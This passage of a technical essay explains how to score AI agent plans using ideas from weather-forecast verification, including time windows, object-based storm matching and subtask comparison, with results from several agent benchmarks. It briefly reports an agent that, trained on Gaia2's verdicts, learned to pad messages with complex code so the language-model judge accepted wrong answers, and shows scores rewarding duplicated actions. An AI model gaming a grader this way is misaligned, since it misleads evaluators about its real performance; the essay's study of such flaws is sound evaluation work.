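Without rearrangement, the flat forecast scores better than the useful one. Allowing values to move by just one slot reverses this. At $w = 3$, the forecast with a somewhat mistimed peak gets the same error as the well-timed one, so Haben and colleagues suggest also reporting how far the values had to move on average. Here that is 0.6 slots for the mistimed forecast and 0 for the well-timed one.

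They considered dynamic time warping, a common method that stretches one series to fit another, but rejected it for two reasons. It keeps events in order, while a household may run the same appliances in a different order each day. It can also merge repeated peaks with little or no penalty. The second problem also matters for scoring agents, because an agent that sends one reminder instead of three has not done the job.

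Allowing actions to be reordered is riskier in a plan. With $w = 1$, an agent could delete the old database just before the switch and receive no penalty. A score that tolerates timing errors therefore needs a separate check on order.

### A time window with a dependency check

Gaia2, Meta's smartphone benchmark, combines the two. The program that Froger and colleagues wrote to judge runs compares only write actions, in this way:

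1. The agent must have used each write tool exactly as often as the reference plan does.
2. The program goes through the reference actions in an order that respects the dependency graph and looks for a matching action by the agent. Details such as the ID of an email must be identical. A language model judges whether free text is equivalent.
3. Every action that has to come first must already have a match earlier in the run.
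4. If the reference plan sets a delay of more than one second, the agent's action must fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time.

A run passes if every reference action finds a match, and otherwise fails.

In the cab task, the agent has to order a cab if no colleague has answered its messages after three minutes. The order must come between 2:55 and 3:25 after the messages. The uneven window makes sense, since an early order cuts short the colleagues' time to answer, while a late one may just reflect the time the model took to respond. The program counts from the preceding action in the graph, so if the agent sends the messages a minute late, the window also shifts a minute later. Like Victor and Purpura's distance based on gaps, this avoids penalizing the same delay twice. For actions due immediately, the annotators write a delay of two seconds so that the timing check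 applies.

With the seven arrows of the server graph, this method would judge all five variants sensibly. The run with the extra lookup passes because a lookup is a read action, and the run with the later notice passes because it violates no arrow. The early deletion fails because it violates an arrow, the missing notice because the count is wrong, and the message to strangers because its recipients are wrong. But all three failures get the same verdict, regardless of how much harm each does. An agent that puts a calendar entry in the wrong place and then corrects it also fails.

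Froger and colleagues compared the program with human labels on 450 runs:

| | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's program | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of passed runs that deserved to pass, so almost half of the runs that the judge passed were failures. This is good evidence for checking actions one at a time, but weaker evidence for the time window, because the figures cover all the checks together and would hardly change if the limit were 20 or 30 seconds.

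An agent could also fool the language model inside the program. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent on the program's verdicts, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the model to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this. The timing check only subtracts one clock time from another, so the code in the messages can't affect it.

### Counting the time a model spends thinking

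Gaia2 has 160 scenarios about timing, each at most five minutes long. The simulated clock normally runs while a model thinks. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock from running during this time, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent, and the score of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent.

The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether thinking time counts. A user who has missed a meeting won't care whether the agent planned badly or thought too long, so the normal setting is the right one for choosing a product. A developer has to know which problem occurred, and so needs results from both settings. Even without the delay, both models failed about two thirds of the scenarios or more, so slowness was only part of the problem. Some scenarios also require several actions almost at once, while the test setup allowed only one at a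 time.

GPT-5's results at three reasoning settings show the trade-off. "Execution" refers to tasks with many write actions but no special emphasis on timing.

| GPT-5 setting | Execution (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

More thinking helped the model choose the right actions but made it miss more deadlines. Each run either passes or fails, so the score of 0.0 doesn't show whether the actions were ten seconds or two minutes late. An average delay, like the one Haben and colleagues report alongside their error, would show how late they were.

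These models are old by now, since Meta introduced the benchmark in a September preprint, *ARE* (2025). But timing still seems to be one of the harder parts. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version from August, left out the timing scenarios and two other groups because leading agents were farthest from mastering all three, even in English. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), published in October, still tests agents on Gaia2, including its timing tasks.

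A simulator can add its own timing errors. *SCLATE* (2026) reran 25 of the timing scenarios and 25 others with Claude Haiku 4.5, on both the original simulator and a new one. Half of the scheduled events, such as incoming messages, arrived within 0.9 seconds of the planned time, and all arrived within 2.0 seconds. These errors are small compared with a 30-second window.

### Early and late are different faults

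A symmetric time window can't separate variants 2 and 3, but an asymmetric one might. The notice can come early but not after the switch, and the deletion can come late but not before the switch. The two actions need opposite windows, so making the whole plan stricter about early actions, or about late ones, would be wrong for one of them.

*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each action its own time window. Its agents follow a conversation, such as one between a customer and a support worker, and start tasks at the right moment. A language model reads the whole conversation, including what comes later, and marks the turns where each action would be appropriate. The timing score gives credit to any action that comes at or before the last of these turns.

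This would work well for the notice but would be a mistake for the deletion, because an agent that deleted the database at the first step would get full credit for timing. Ding and colleagues use a separate measure for actions triggered outside the marked range, so an evaluator has to read both measures together.

For the server move, the correct windows would be "any time before the switch" for the notice and "any time after the switch" for the deletion. These windows set the same constraints as the arrows in the dependency graph. A window adds something only when the length of time matters, for example if customers need a day's warning or the company wants to keep the old database for a week after the switch.

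### Acting twice to be safe

Windows reduce the incentive to blur a forecast but don't remove it. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, calculates which forecasts score highest when the match with the weather is imperfect. The Fractions Skill Score favors forecasts that are somewhat too uniform. At a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and observed fractions, the gain from this excess uniformity is about 0.01 or less, compared with about 0.1 for the Brier Divergence Skill Score, another neighborhood score. The Fractions Skill Score's advantage over the Brier Divergence Skill Score is greatest with small windows and disappears with very large ones.

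An agent can't blur an action, so this finding matters less for plans than another of Antonio's results, that the Fractions Skill Score often favors forecasts with too many events. The effect can exceed 0.05 when the correlation is below 0.5.

The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose it knows that the notice belongs in one of two slots, with equal probability, and that the slots are at least one window apart. If it picks one, it scores 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. If it sends the notice in both slots, $n$ windows contain the reference action, $2n$ contain one of the agent's, and $n$ of those overlap. The score is then

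$$\frac{2n}{n + 2n} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Sending everything twice is therefore the better strategy. This is merely annoying for a notice but would be serious for a payment. Antonio recommends choosing the rain thresholds so that both maps have the same share of rainy squares. Gaia2 has a rule with the same purpose, which requires the agent to use each write tool exactly as often as the reference plan does. An evaluator who uses windows should add such a rule.

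### How wide the window should be

Gaia2 passes an action that comes 25 seconds late and fails one that comes 26 seconds late. A strict cutoff like this is right when there is a real deadline, such as a train's departure. Most messages lose their value more gradually, so a score that falls with the delay, such as $1 - d/n$, describes the loss better. It also lets a developer see that a new version of an agent is one minute late instead of three, when both versions would fail under Gaia2's cutoff.

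A window that is too narrow brings back the double penalty, and one that is too wide gives credit to almost anything. Haben and colleagues conclude that the right limit depends on the problem. Evaluators can avoid choosing one width by reporting the score at several, as Roberts and Lean do. Readers can then see how much tolerance an agent needs before its timing looks acceptable.

An evaluator could estimate the width from data by adapting Victor and Purpura's procedure. They try many values of $q$ and look for the one that best groups responses by the sight or sound that caused them. The evaluator could collect runs that people have accepted or rejected for their timing, find the width that best separates the two groups, and test it on new runs. This requires many labeled runs for each kind of action, because a width that suits cab orders may not suit database backups.

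When there are no such labels, the best guide is how much a delay would harm the user. If a cab takes ten minutes to arrive and the user has fifteen minutes to spare, the order can be up to five minutes late without doing harm. A single window rarely fits a whole plan, since a notice can often go out hours early but a cab can't. Evaluators should fix the widths before they see the results. In the table for the server move, every score except that of variant 5 rises as the window gets wider, so anyone who chooses the width afterwards can make almost any agent look punctual.

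## Comparing whole subtasks instead of single steps

A tolerance window scores each action separately, so the late notice and the early deletion get the same score at every width. The forecasters' object-based methods compare whole storms instead. Evaluators can similarly compare whole subtasks of a plan, such as preparing for the server move or cleaning up after it.

### How MODE compares storms

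MODE, the Method for Object-Based Diagnostic Evaluation, comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. *Object-based verification of precipitation forecasts. Part I* (2006) applied it to broad rain areas. Davis, Brown and Bullock (2006) extended it to smaller and more intense storms on a 4 km grid in *Object-Based Verification of Precipitation Forecasts. Part II*. The steps below follow METplus' software manual, *MODE Tool*.

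1. Smooth both maps by replacing the rain in each grid square with the average over a circle around it.
2. Keep only the squares where the smoothed rain exceeds a threshold.
3. Treat each connected region of these squares as one object, and put the original rain values back inside it.
4. Measure the attributes of each object, such as its area, center, tilt and rain intensity.
5. Compare every forecast object with every observed object, and combine the comparisons into one number, the total interest.
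6. If the total interest of a pair is high enough, match the two objects. The same test can merge neighboring objects on one map.

Davis and colleagues averaged over a radius of 16 km, set the threshold at 5 mm of rain an hour, and ignored areas smaller than 400 square kilometers. They chose the radius because it produced outlines like those a person would draw.

The total interest is a weighted average. For each attribute $i$, let $I_i$ be the interest, which is 1 if the two objects agree closely and 0 if they don't. Let $w_i$ be the weight of the attribute and $C_i$ the confidence in its measurement. Then

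$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i C_i I_i}{\sum_i w_i C_i}.$$

Suppose two storms are close together (interest 0.9, weight 2), have fairly similar areas (0.6, weight 1), and tilt in very different directions (0.1, weight 1). With full confidence in all three, the total interest is $2.5/4 \approx 0.63$, too low for a match if the threshold is 0.7. But a nearly round storm has no clear tilt, so MODE gives its angle a low confidence. If that confidence is 0, the total interest rises to $2.4/3 = 0.8$ and the storms match.

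### Storms that come late

Davis and colleagues linked rain areas on consecutive hourly maps into rain systems, each with a start, an end and a duration, because a single map can't show that a storm came late. They compared forecasts for the United States from May to July 2003 with radar and rain-gauge data. The forecast rain systems came about an hour late in all three regions, while the position errors varied by region. They concluded that timing and position errors were generally unrelated. A score that combined the two would have hidden the consistent delay.

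A later version of the software, described in METplus' *MODE Time Domain Tool*, stacks the hourly maps and outlines storms in the whole stack. According to *Session 5*, a tutorial from the US Developmental Testbed Center, it also smooths over time by averaging each map with the maps just before and after it, which helps keep a storm from being split up.

For each pair of storms, the software subtracts the observed start, end, center and duration from the forecast ones. A start difference of +2 means the forecast storm began two time steps late, and −2 means two steps early. (For the center, the manual's table of output columns gives the opposite sign from its main text, so users should check the sign.) A storm that lasts from the third time step to the ninth has a duration of seven, because both ends count.

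These differences stay separate because, according to METplus, no single number can measure the gap between two points in space and time in a physically meaningful way. An earlier version did use a single number. In *Spatial and Temporal Object-based Evaluation of Numerical Precipitation Forecasts*, Davis, Brown and Bullock converted time into distance at 30 meters per second, so a three-hour delay counted about as much as a 300 km error. If they had used each storm's own speed instead, a 100 km error for a storm moving at 3 meters per second would have counted about as much as a nine-hour timing error.

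The current software still partly has this problem, since it combines errors in space and time when it decides which storms match. By default, it weights all eight attributes equally. Evaluators of plans make a similar choice when they add lateness and omission together. For example, Victor and Purpura's $q$ sets how many steps of delay are as bad as one missing action.

### Displacement, volume and pattern

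The contiguous rain area method is older than MODE. Ebert and McBride introduced it in *Verification of precipitation in weather systems* (2000). An evaluator draws a contour around the rain on both maps, for instance at 20 mm a day, and slides the forecast until it fits the observed rain as closely as possible. The total error then splits into three parts, much like Hoffman's, but for one rain area at a time. CAWCR's *CRA verification*, from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, gives the formulas:

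$$\text{MSE}_{\text{total}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{displacement}} + \text{MSE}_{\text{volume}} + \text{MSE}_{\text{pattern}},$$

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{displacement}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{total}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{shifted}}, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{volume}} = (\bar F - \bar X)^2.$$

Here $\text{MSE}_{\text{shifted}}$ is the mean squared error after the slide, $\bar F$ is the average forecast rain, and $\bar X$ is the average observed rain. The pattern error is the remaining error.

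Suppose four squares in a row have 4, 8, 0 and 0 mm of observed rain, and the forecast was 0, 0, 6 and 10 mm. The mean squared error is 54. Sliding the forecast two squares to the left reduces it to 2, so displacement, or rain forecast in the wrong place, accounts for 52 of the 54. The forecast averages 4 mm and the observations average 3 mm, so the volume error, which is the square of that difference, is 1. The remaining 1 is error in the pattern.

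The method needs a forecast good enough to match with observed rain. *Toward better understanding of the contiguous rain area (CRA) method* (Ebert and Gallus, 2009) tested it on artificial forecasts with known errors. It identified the errors in simple geometric shapes only when it could match areas that don't overlap. On shifted radar maps, it failed when the rain threshold was high and the displacement was more than 200 km. CAWCR warns that the results lean toward "decent" forecasts, since the others produce no reliable location error. Averages for agents would have the same bias, because an agent that gives up halfway never starts the clean-up and so has no delay to measure. Evaluators have to count such cases separately.

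Sliding also works on a plan. Variant 1, with the extra lookup, has no position matches, but all eight actions match if an evaluator slides the list back one place, so its whole error is displacement. For variants 2 and 3, no slide produces more than the four matches they already have, because only one action has moved far. Sliding the whole plan finds a shift but not a single displaced action, so evaluators need to compare units smaller than the whole plan.

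### The server move as three subtasks

A subtask is a group of actions that serves one purpose. The server move divides naturally into preparation (notify, back up, verify), transfer (load, test, switch) and clean-up (delete, report). An evaluator assigns each of the agent's actions to a subtask according to its purpose, wherever it occurs, and then measures five attributes:

- *Start* is the step of the first action in the subtask.
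- *End* is the step of the last one.
- *Duration* is the number of steps from start to end, counting both.
- *Completeness* is the share of the expected actions that the agent carried out correctly.
- *Content* is the share of the agent's actions in the subtask that were correct.

The table gives the differences in start, end and duration, in that order, as agent minus reference. The calendar lookup belongs to no subtask.

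| | Preparation (steps 1–3) | Transfer (steps 4–6) | Clean-up (steps 7–8) | Missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1, extra lookup | +1, +1, 0 | +1, +1, 0 | +1, +1, 0 | nothing |
| Variant 2, later notice | 0, +1, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, 0, 0 | nothing |
| Variant 3, early deletion | 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, 0 | −3, 0, +3 | nothing |
| Variant 4, no notice | 0, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 | notice missing |
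| Variant 5, wrong recipients | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | notice wrong |

In variant 2, no start or end moves by more than one step. In variant 3, the clean-up starts three steps early and spans five steps instead of two, with the entire transfer in the middle. The two variants have identical Fractions Skill Scores, so a developer who sees only those scores has no reason to look at one more closely than the other. The table identifies the clean-up in variant 3 as the problem and shows which way it moved.

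The differences also make a shift easy to recognize. In variant 1, every subtask starts and ends one step late and none takes longer, so the agent must have spent an extra step before the first subtask. In variant 4, completeness for the preparation is 2/3, which explains why everything after it comes one step early.

Adding up the differences would lose this information. The sizes of the start and end differences total 6 for the extra lookup, 5 each for the early deletion and the missing notice, 2 for the late notice, and 0 for the message to strangers. The plan with the harmless lookup would therefore rank worst, and the plan that messages strangers would rank best.

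The table still doesn't show how much harm an early clean-up does. Suppose the agent had sent the final report at step 4 and deleted the database last. Clean-up would again run from step 4 to step 8, and every number in the row would be the same. An early report would mislead the company, but the service would stay up. The developer has to look inside the subtask to see which action came early.

Measuring duration is useful even when an agent completes every subgoal, because a count of completed subgoals doesn't show delays. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 long desktop tasks averaging 9.2 subgoals each. In those tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on actions that served none of them.

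### Milestones in ToolSandbox

Some tests of agents already use units between a single action and a whole task. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test from Apple with 1,032 scenarios, checks for key events called milestones. In one scenario, which has four milestones, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order. Then it has to call the messaging tool, and the message has to appear in the phone's database.

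For each milestone $v_i$, a program measures how closely each turn of the conversation resembles it, on a scale from 0 to 1. It considers every assignment $f$ of turns to milestones that respects the dependency graph, and keeps the best average over the $m$ milestones:

$$\text{score} = \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, f(v_i)).$$

An agent that reaches the first three milestones but never gets the message into the database scores 3/4. Lu and colleagues also list forbidden events that reduce the score to 0. They count turns separately, so a slow agent can still get full marks for its milestones.

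In scenarios where one tool depends on a setting that another tool changes, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 84.5. Lu and colleagues explain that the larger models tended to make dependent calls at the same time, for example trying to send a message while still turning on the cellular service. In the simulator, such simultaneous calls always go wrong. GPT-4o, another large model, scored 84.0, so size alone doesn't explain the results. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

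Milestones also help explain failures. In one run, GPT-4o used up its turns on the phone's settings and never finished the task. An outcome test would have recorded only the failure, but the milestones showed that GPT-4o had fixed the settings and requested the current location. Lu and colleagues therefore concluded that it needed to solve such problems in fewer turns.

A milestone marks only one moment in a subtask, so it can miss a mistimed action elsewhere in that subtask. Suppose an evaluator of the server move sets one milestone for the completion of each subtask. In variant 3, preparation is complete at step 3, the transfer at step 7 and the clean-up at step 8, so all three milestones come in the right order and the plan gets full marks. A separate milestone for the deletion would help, but only if the evaluator defines it as the call to the deletion tool. If the milestone is that the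 old database no longer exists, the program can match it with a moment after the switch, because the database is still gone then.

Writing milestones takes a lot of work. One expert wrote the scenarios, a second tried to complete them, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed. Lu and colleagues say this makes the test harder to expand.

### Who decides where a subtask ends

The server move gives a clear result partly because its subtask boundaries separate the transfer from the deletion. Suppose an evaluator instead puts both in one subtask, "replace the old server", which covers steps 4 to 7 and leaves the final report on its own at step 8. In variant 3, the agent still carries out the same four actions in steps 4 to 7, but in a different order, so every difference in start, end and duration is 0. The late notice still produces differences of one step, so the comparison would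 favor variant 3, the plan that takes the service down.

Boundaries should therefore separate actions whose order matters, such as the switch and the deletion. Usually, more than one choice of boundaries works well. If the evaluator divides the plan into steps 1 to 5 and steps 6 to 8, variant 2 shows no differences, and in variant 3 the second subtask starts two steps early.

When people are given a list of subtasks, they agree closely on which actions belong to each one. For *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators and reviewers independently labeled each step with the subtask it served. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.987, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best language-model judge scored 97.0 on this labeling, compared with 98.4 for people. This matters because annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task. But the annotators worked from a finished list, drafted by a language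 model and corrected by people, so their high agreement doesn't show that two people would divide a task in the same way.

*AgentLens* (2026) uses the same seven rules for every task instead of a separate list for each one. The rules sort a coding agent's actions into exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration, and *AgentLens* then checks whether these stages come in the expected order. The stages are probably too broad to help with the server move, because loading, switching and deleting would all count as implementation.

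In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), a coding agent declares its own phases, starting a new one whenever it adopts a new explanation of the problem it is working on. This may suit collecting training data, but it is risky for scoring. In variant 3, the agent could label the deletion as part of the transfer, and then no start or end would differ by more than one step. The evaluator would notice only because the clean-up would lack one of its two actions. Evaluators should decide for themselves which expected actions belong to each subtask, regardless of the agent's labels.

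Forecasters haven't settled where to draw boundaries either. Davis and colleagues compared their rain systems with those that Davis and two other researchers had picked out by hand in an earlier study, using much of the same data. The two sets overlapped considerably but differed almost as much. Davis and colleagues point out that two human analysts would also disagree, and that a realistic aim is to reach the same conclusions about the forecasts. An evaluator can apply this test to plans by grouping the actions in several reasonable ways. If a fault shows up in only one grouping, the evaluator should read the actions before drawing a conclusion.

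### Interleaved, split and merged subtasks

An agent may work on two subtasks at once. In variant 2, preparation runs from step 1 to step 4 and the transfer from step 3 to step 6, and the overlap does no harm. Penalizing every overlap would be wrong, but an overlap is a good reason to check the dependency graph. It is also a reason to assign actions to subtasks by purpose instead of cutting the trajectory into consecutive blocks.

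Few actions seem to serve two subtasks at once. Wang and colleagues found such actions in fewer than 2 percent of steps, but they left out tasks with independent subgoals, where interleaving is probably more common.

Splits and merges also occur in storm forecasts, which may show two small storms where the radar shows one large one. The time version of MODE links each pair of forecast and observed storms whose total interest is high enough, then puts all storms connected by these links, directly or through other storms, into one cluster. If two forecast storms match the same observed storm, the software compares them as a group with that storm.

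This works for an agent that loads the database in two batches, since both batches belong to the transfer. It works less well if the agent runs one script that loads, tests, switches and deletes. The script matches both the transfer and the clean-up, so the rule would combine the two into one object. The evaluator could then no longer tell from the comparison whether the deletion came early, and would have to read the script or its log.

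Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, measure splits and merges directly. They test agents that work with images and can make several tool calls in one step, so their reference plan is a series of steps, each with a set of calls. They first pair each expected call with the most similar call to the same tool, regardless of when it occurred, though identical calls can leave several pairings equally good. Three scores then compare the steps:

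- *Step coherence* measures splitting. If the matched calls of one reference step are spread over $k$ of the agent's steps, that step scores $1/k$.
- *Merge purity* measures merging. If an agent makes the calls of two equally large reference steps all at once, and they match equally well, the score is 0. If it keeps them apart, the score is 1.
- *Order consistency* is the share of pairs in the right order, among pairs of matched calls that come from different steps in both plans.

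Zhou and colleagues multiply all three scores by the share of expected calls the agent made, so that an agent can't score well by matching a few easy calls. GPT-5 had the best results, with 0.502 for step coherence, 0.453 for merge purity and 0.290 for order consistency. It made 62.7 percent of the expected calls, and dividing by this share gives averages of about 0.80, 0.72 and 0.46 for the matched calls alone.

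The last figure seems too low, because calls in random order would average about 0.5. Runs with no pair to compare may have lowered it, if they count as 0. Low step coherence is also less serious than low merge purity. An agent that makes three independent calls one after another only loses time, while one that makes dependent calls at the same time can fail, as the larger models did in ToolSandbox.

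Order consistency becomes more useful with subtasks. If every action of the server move is its own step, variants 2 and 3 both score 25/28, since each reverses three pairs. If the three subtasks are the reference steps, only the 21 pairs of actions from different subtasks count. The late notice reverses one of these pairs, because it comes after the loading, and scores 20/21. The early deletion reverses three and scores 18/21.

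### Too many settings

MODE has many adjustable settings that affect its results. Davis and colleagues measured how often forecast and observed systems matched by dividing hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The same forecasts scored 0.52 when forecast systems were required to last at least six hours, and 0.38 when the same was required of observed systems.

As a partial remedy, METplus can run MODE with every combination of the chosen smoothing radii and thresholds, so users can see whether a conclusion depends on one setting.

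Comparing plans takes fewer settings than comparing storms, because actions are already separate and don't have to be outlined in a field of numbers. Smoothing and size limits would even do harm. The time version of MODE discards storms below a minimum size (2,000 grid cells in the manual's sample settings, 0 in the DTC tutorial), but the smallest object in a plan is a single action, and a single deletion can take down a service. If evaluators don't combine the differences into one score, they don't need weights either. They still have to choose how to group actions and how large a difference deserves attention, and they should do both before they see the results.

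### Right on time and wrong inside

A subtask can start and end exactly when it should and still have its actions in the wrong order. If the agent loads the new server, switches traffic to it and only then tests it, the transfer has the correct start, end, duration and actions, but customers are using the server before it has been tested. Four of the seven arrows in the dependency graph connect actions within the same subtask, and a comparison of starts and ends can't check any of them. Evaluators should therefore apply the graph within subtasks as well as between them.

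Checking the result of each subtask can still miss a badly timed action. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scores each subtask from 0 to 1 based on files, test results and other evidence at the end of the run. This measures completeness well and gives partial credit for unfinished work. But the new server would pass its test by the end of the run, and there would be no evidence that the deletion came too early.

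Variant 5 is perfectly timed in all three subtasks, and only the content shows that the notice went to the wrong people. This result depends on the evaluator treating the message to strangers as a failed attempt at the notice. If the evaluator treats it as an unrelated action, preparation starts one step late and the notice is missing, as if the agent had never tried to send it.

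## Deciding which action counts as which, and testing the score

An evaluator can call the notice in variant 2 late only after deciding that the notice at step 4 is the one that belonged at step 1. This decision about which action counts as which is the *correspondence*. It is easy in the server move because no action occurs twice. But agents often repeat actions, and then several correspondences can fit equally well but place the error at different times.

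### One backup where there should be two

Suppose an agent has to install an update, and the reference plan has five steps:

1. Back up the database.
2. Install the update.
3. Test it.
4. Back up the database again.
5. Send a report.

Both backups use the same command. The agent installs the update, makes a backup, tests and reports, so one backup is missing. There are two ways to describe what happened:

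| The agent's backup counts as | Timing of that backup | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The backup at step 1 | one step late | the backup at step 4 |
| The backup at step 4 | two steps early | the backup at step 1 |

Programs usually choose a correspondence by optimization. An *optimal alignment* turns one list into the other with the fewest edits possible, and its pairs must be in the same order in both lists. An *optimal one-to-one matching* pairs each action with at most one action in the other list to maximize the pairs' total similarity. It can pair actions in any order.

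Neither one-to-one matching nor alignment can determine which planned backup the agent's backup corresponds to here. With either choice, matching finds four pairs of identical actions and alignment needs three edits. If the agent's backup is the one from step 1, the installation has moved (a deletion and an insertion) and the later backup is missing. If it is the one from step 4, the test has moved and the earlier backup is missing. A third alignment, also with three edits, treats the agent's backup as extra and both planned backups as missing.

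An evaluator has to choose a convention for breaking the tie. Picking the nearest backup is reasonable and would make the action one step late.

The most important fact about this run is that no backup existed when the agent installed the update, so a failed installation could have permanently destroyed the data. Checking whether a backup existed before the installation gives the same answer whichever correspondence is chosen.

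### When did the agent go wrong?

*Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) measured how often ties like this change a conclusion. It used trajectories from a study by Raj and colleagues, in which agents did the same coding or database task twice, once as written and once with a small change such as shuffled headers. Raj and colleagues gave later differences more weight because they reasoned that some uncertainty is normal at the start of a task, while late differences suggest unreliable execution.

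For each pair of trajectories, Zhang and colleagues looked at every alignment with the fewest edits and found the earliest and latest average position of those edits, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They called positions below 0.40 early and above 0.50 late. Of 1,699 pairs, 1,586 contained a difference. Two fixed tie-breaking rules that both give optimal alignments led to different labels for 55.9 percent of these 1,586 pairs. In 47.5 percent, the range reached from early to late, so an evaluator could have reported either.

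The problem was worst for agents that use one tool repeatedly. The range averaged 0.466 of the run for Codex but only 0.094 for OpenHands, which used a wider mix of tools. On database tasks with shuffled headers, the average position of Codex's differences could fall anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Raj and colleagues reported 0.217 and concluded that Codex went astray early. Of their study's three claims about early or late differences, equally good alignments reverse the two about Codex but not the one about OpenHands.

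Both studies compared only tool names, so two calls to the same tool looked identical even if they did different things. Comparing the arguments as well would probably remove many of the ties.

It wouldn't remove all of them, because some plans repeat a call exactly. Zhang and colleagues took one such trajectory from M³-Bench, the test of agents that work with images, and compared it with itself. The comparison has 32 optimal matchings, some of which pair an early call with its identical copy from a later step, making the order look reversed. Depending on the matching used, this perfect copy's order score ranges from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, and its score for keeping steps together ranges from 0.43 to 1.

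Ties affected these scores in 14 of roughly 210 published tasks. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check whether the ties had changed any model's ranking, because M³-Bench's developers had not released the models' individual runs.

### Ties that change what training rewards

Ties can do more damage in training. MatchTIR, a method for training models to use tools, rewards each call that matches a call in the reference. If the reference contains one search and the agent makes that search twice, either copy can receive the reward. The total reward is the same either way, but the choice of copy determines which step training encourages.

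MatchTIR also compares each run with other attempts at the same task, so a step gets positive credit only if its reward is above the average. Zhang and colleagues had a released MatchTIR model attempt 200 tasks four times each. Of the 495 runs with two to eight calls, 93 had ties that could change the reward for some call by at least 0.10. These runs came from 20 groups of attempts, and in 14 of those groups, choosing another optimal matching changed the sign of the credit for some step. Training would therefore encourage that step under one matching and discourage it under another. In a second experiment with different tasks, the sign changed in 14 of 22 groups.

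A tie in one run can change the credit for another run that has no ties. If the tie lets a run's reward vary by $w$ in a group of $n$ runs, the group average can vary by $w/n$. With four runs and $w = 0.4$, the average can move by 0.1, enough to turn another run's credit from +0.05 to −0.05.

The released program breaks ties in favor of earlier calls because it lists calls in the order they occurred. Compared with the average over all optimal matchings, calls in the first half of a run received 0.196 more reward than calls in the second half. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the list, the total reward stayed the same but more of it went to later calls. When they shuffled the list many times, the average preference for early calls nearly disappeared. Training with the original program could therefore unintentionally push an agent to act early.

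One remedy is to use only the credits whose sign is the same under every optimal matching. In the affected groups, this kept 76.0 percent of the nonzero credits in the first experiment and 70.4 percent in the second.

The 14 reversals occurred under the credit calculation described in the MatchTIR paper, which the public quick-start version doesn't appear to switch on. With the quick-start settings, 6 of the 20 groups had a reversal. After excluding identical calls and tool errors, 7 groups remained, and none had a reversal. Zhang and colleagues tested only one trained model. They didn't train new agents with different tie-breaking rules, so it is unknown whether the reversals make the finished agent any worse.

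### Full marks for an inexact plan

A score also needs a rule for actions that have no counterpart in the reference plan. Earth-Agent, a test of agents that analyze satellite images, divides the length $\ell$ of the correct prefix by the length $m$ of the reference plan. The score $\ell/m$ is 1 whenever the agent begins with the whole reference plan, whatever it does afterwards. An agent that completed the server move perfectly and then also deleted the new database would get full marks.

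Zhang and colleagues checked 1,532 results from 26 agent setups. In 218 of them, or 14.23 percent, the trajectory differed from the reference but still scored 1. They replaced the score with

$$\frac{\ell}{\max(m, n)},$$

which is 1 only if the two lists are identical. This reversed the order of nine pairs of setups and moved one based on GPT-4o into first place, ahead of one based on DeepSeek-V3.1. The change at the top remained when they left out any one of the 59 tasks.

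They don't claim that the extra steps did any harm or that the agents' final answers were worse. In another test, MCPEval, the same kind of flaw affected only 6 percent of results, below the threshold they had set in advance for an important effect. The repair is right for a score meant to measure exact agreement. It is less useful for judging harm, since an agent that finishes the server move and then looks at a calendar gets 8/9, the same score as one that finishes the move and then deletes the new database.

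### Testing with harmless and harmful differences

People who make a score more tolerant usually test whether it now ignores harmless differences. Zhang and colleagues argue for a two-sided test, which also checks that the score still registers differences known to be harmful.

Their short proof shows that harmless cases are not enough to test a scoring rule. A rule that passes every harmless test would still pass if it were changed to treat one harmful plan, which isn't among the tests, exactly like the reference. Even a rule that gives every plan full marks passes every harmless test.

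They demonstrated this with code. One harmless way to rewrite a function is to put it inside another function, called a wrapper. A comparison rule that strips off the wrapper removes this difference completely. But it also erased all eight faults that the researchers planted in the code, and all eight in a later test on other software. A more careful rule, which puts the original function back in place but keeps whatever else the wrapper does, preserved every fault in both tests.

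An earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, which used changes an agent had made itself, failed by the standards they had set in advance. They present the planted faults as a way to find out why. They also withdrew one early result because four of its test cases didn't exist. Passing the test shows only that a rule preserves the kinds of harm the testers thought to include.

For the server move, variants 1 and 2 can serve as the harmless cases and variants 3, 4 and 5 as the harmful ones. Here is how some of the earlier scores do:

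| Rule | Harmless variants accepted (of 2) | Harmful variants rejected (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 3 |
| In-order match | 1 | 3 |
| Any-order match | 2 | 2 |
| Fractions Skill Score, width 7, pass mark 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaia2's method with the seven arrows | 2 | 3 |

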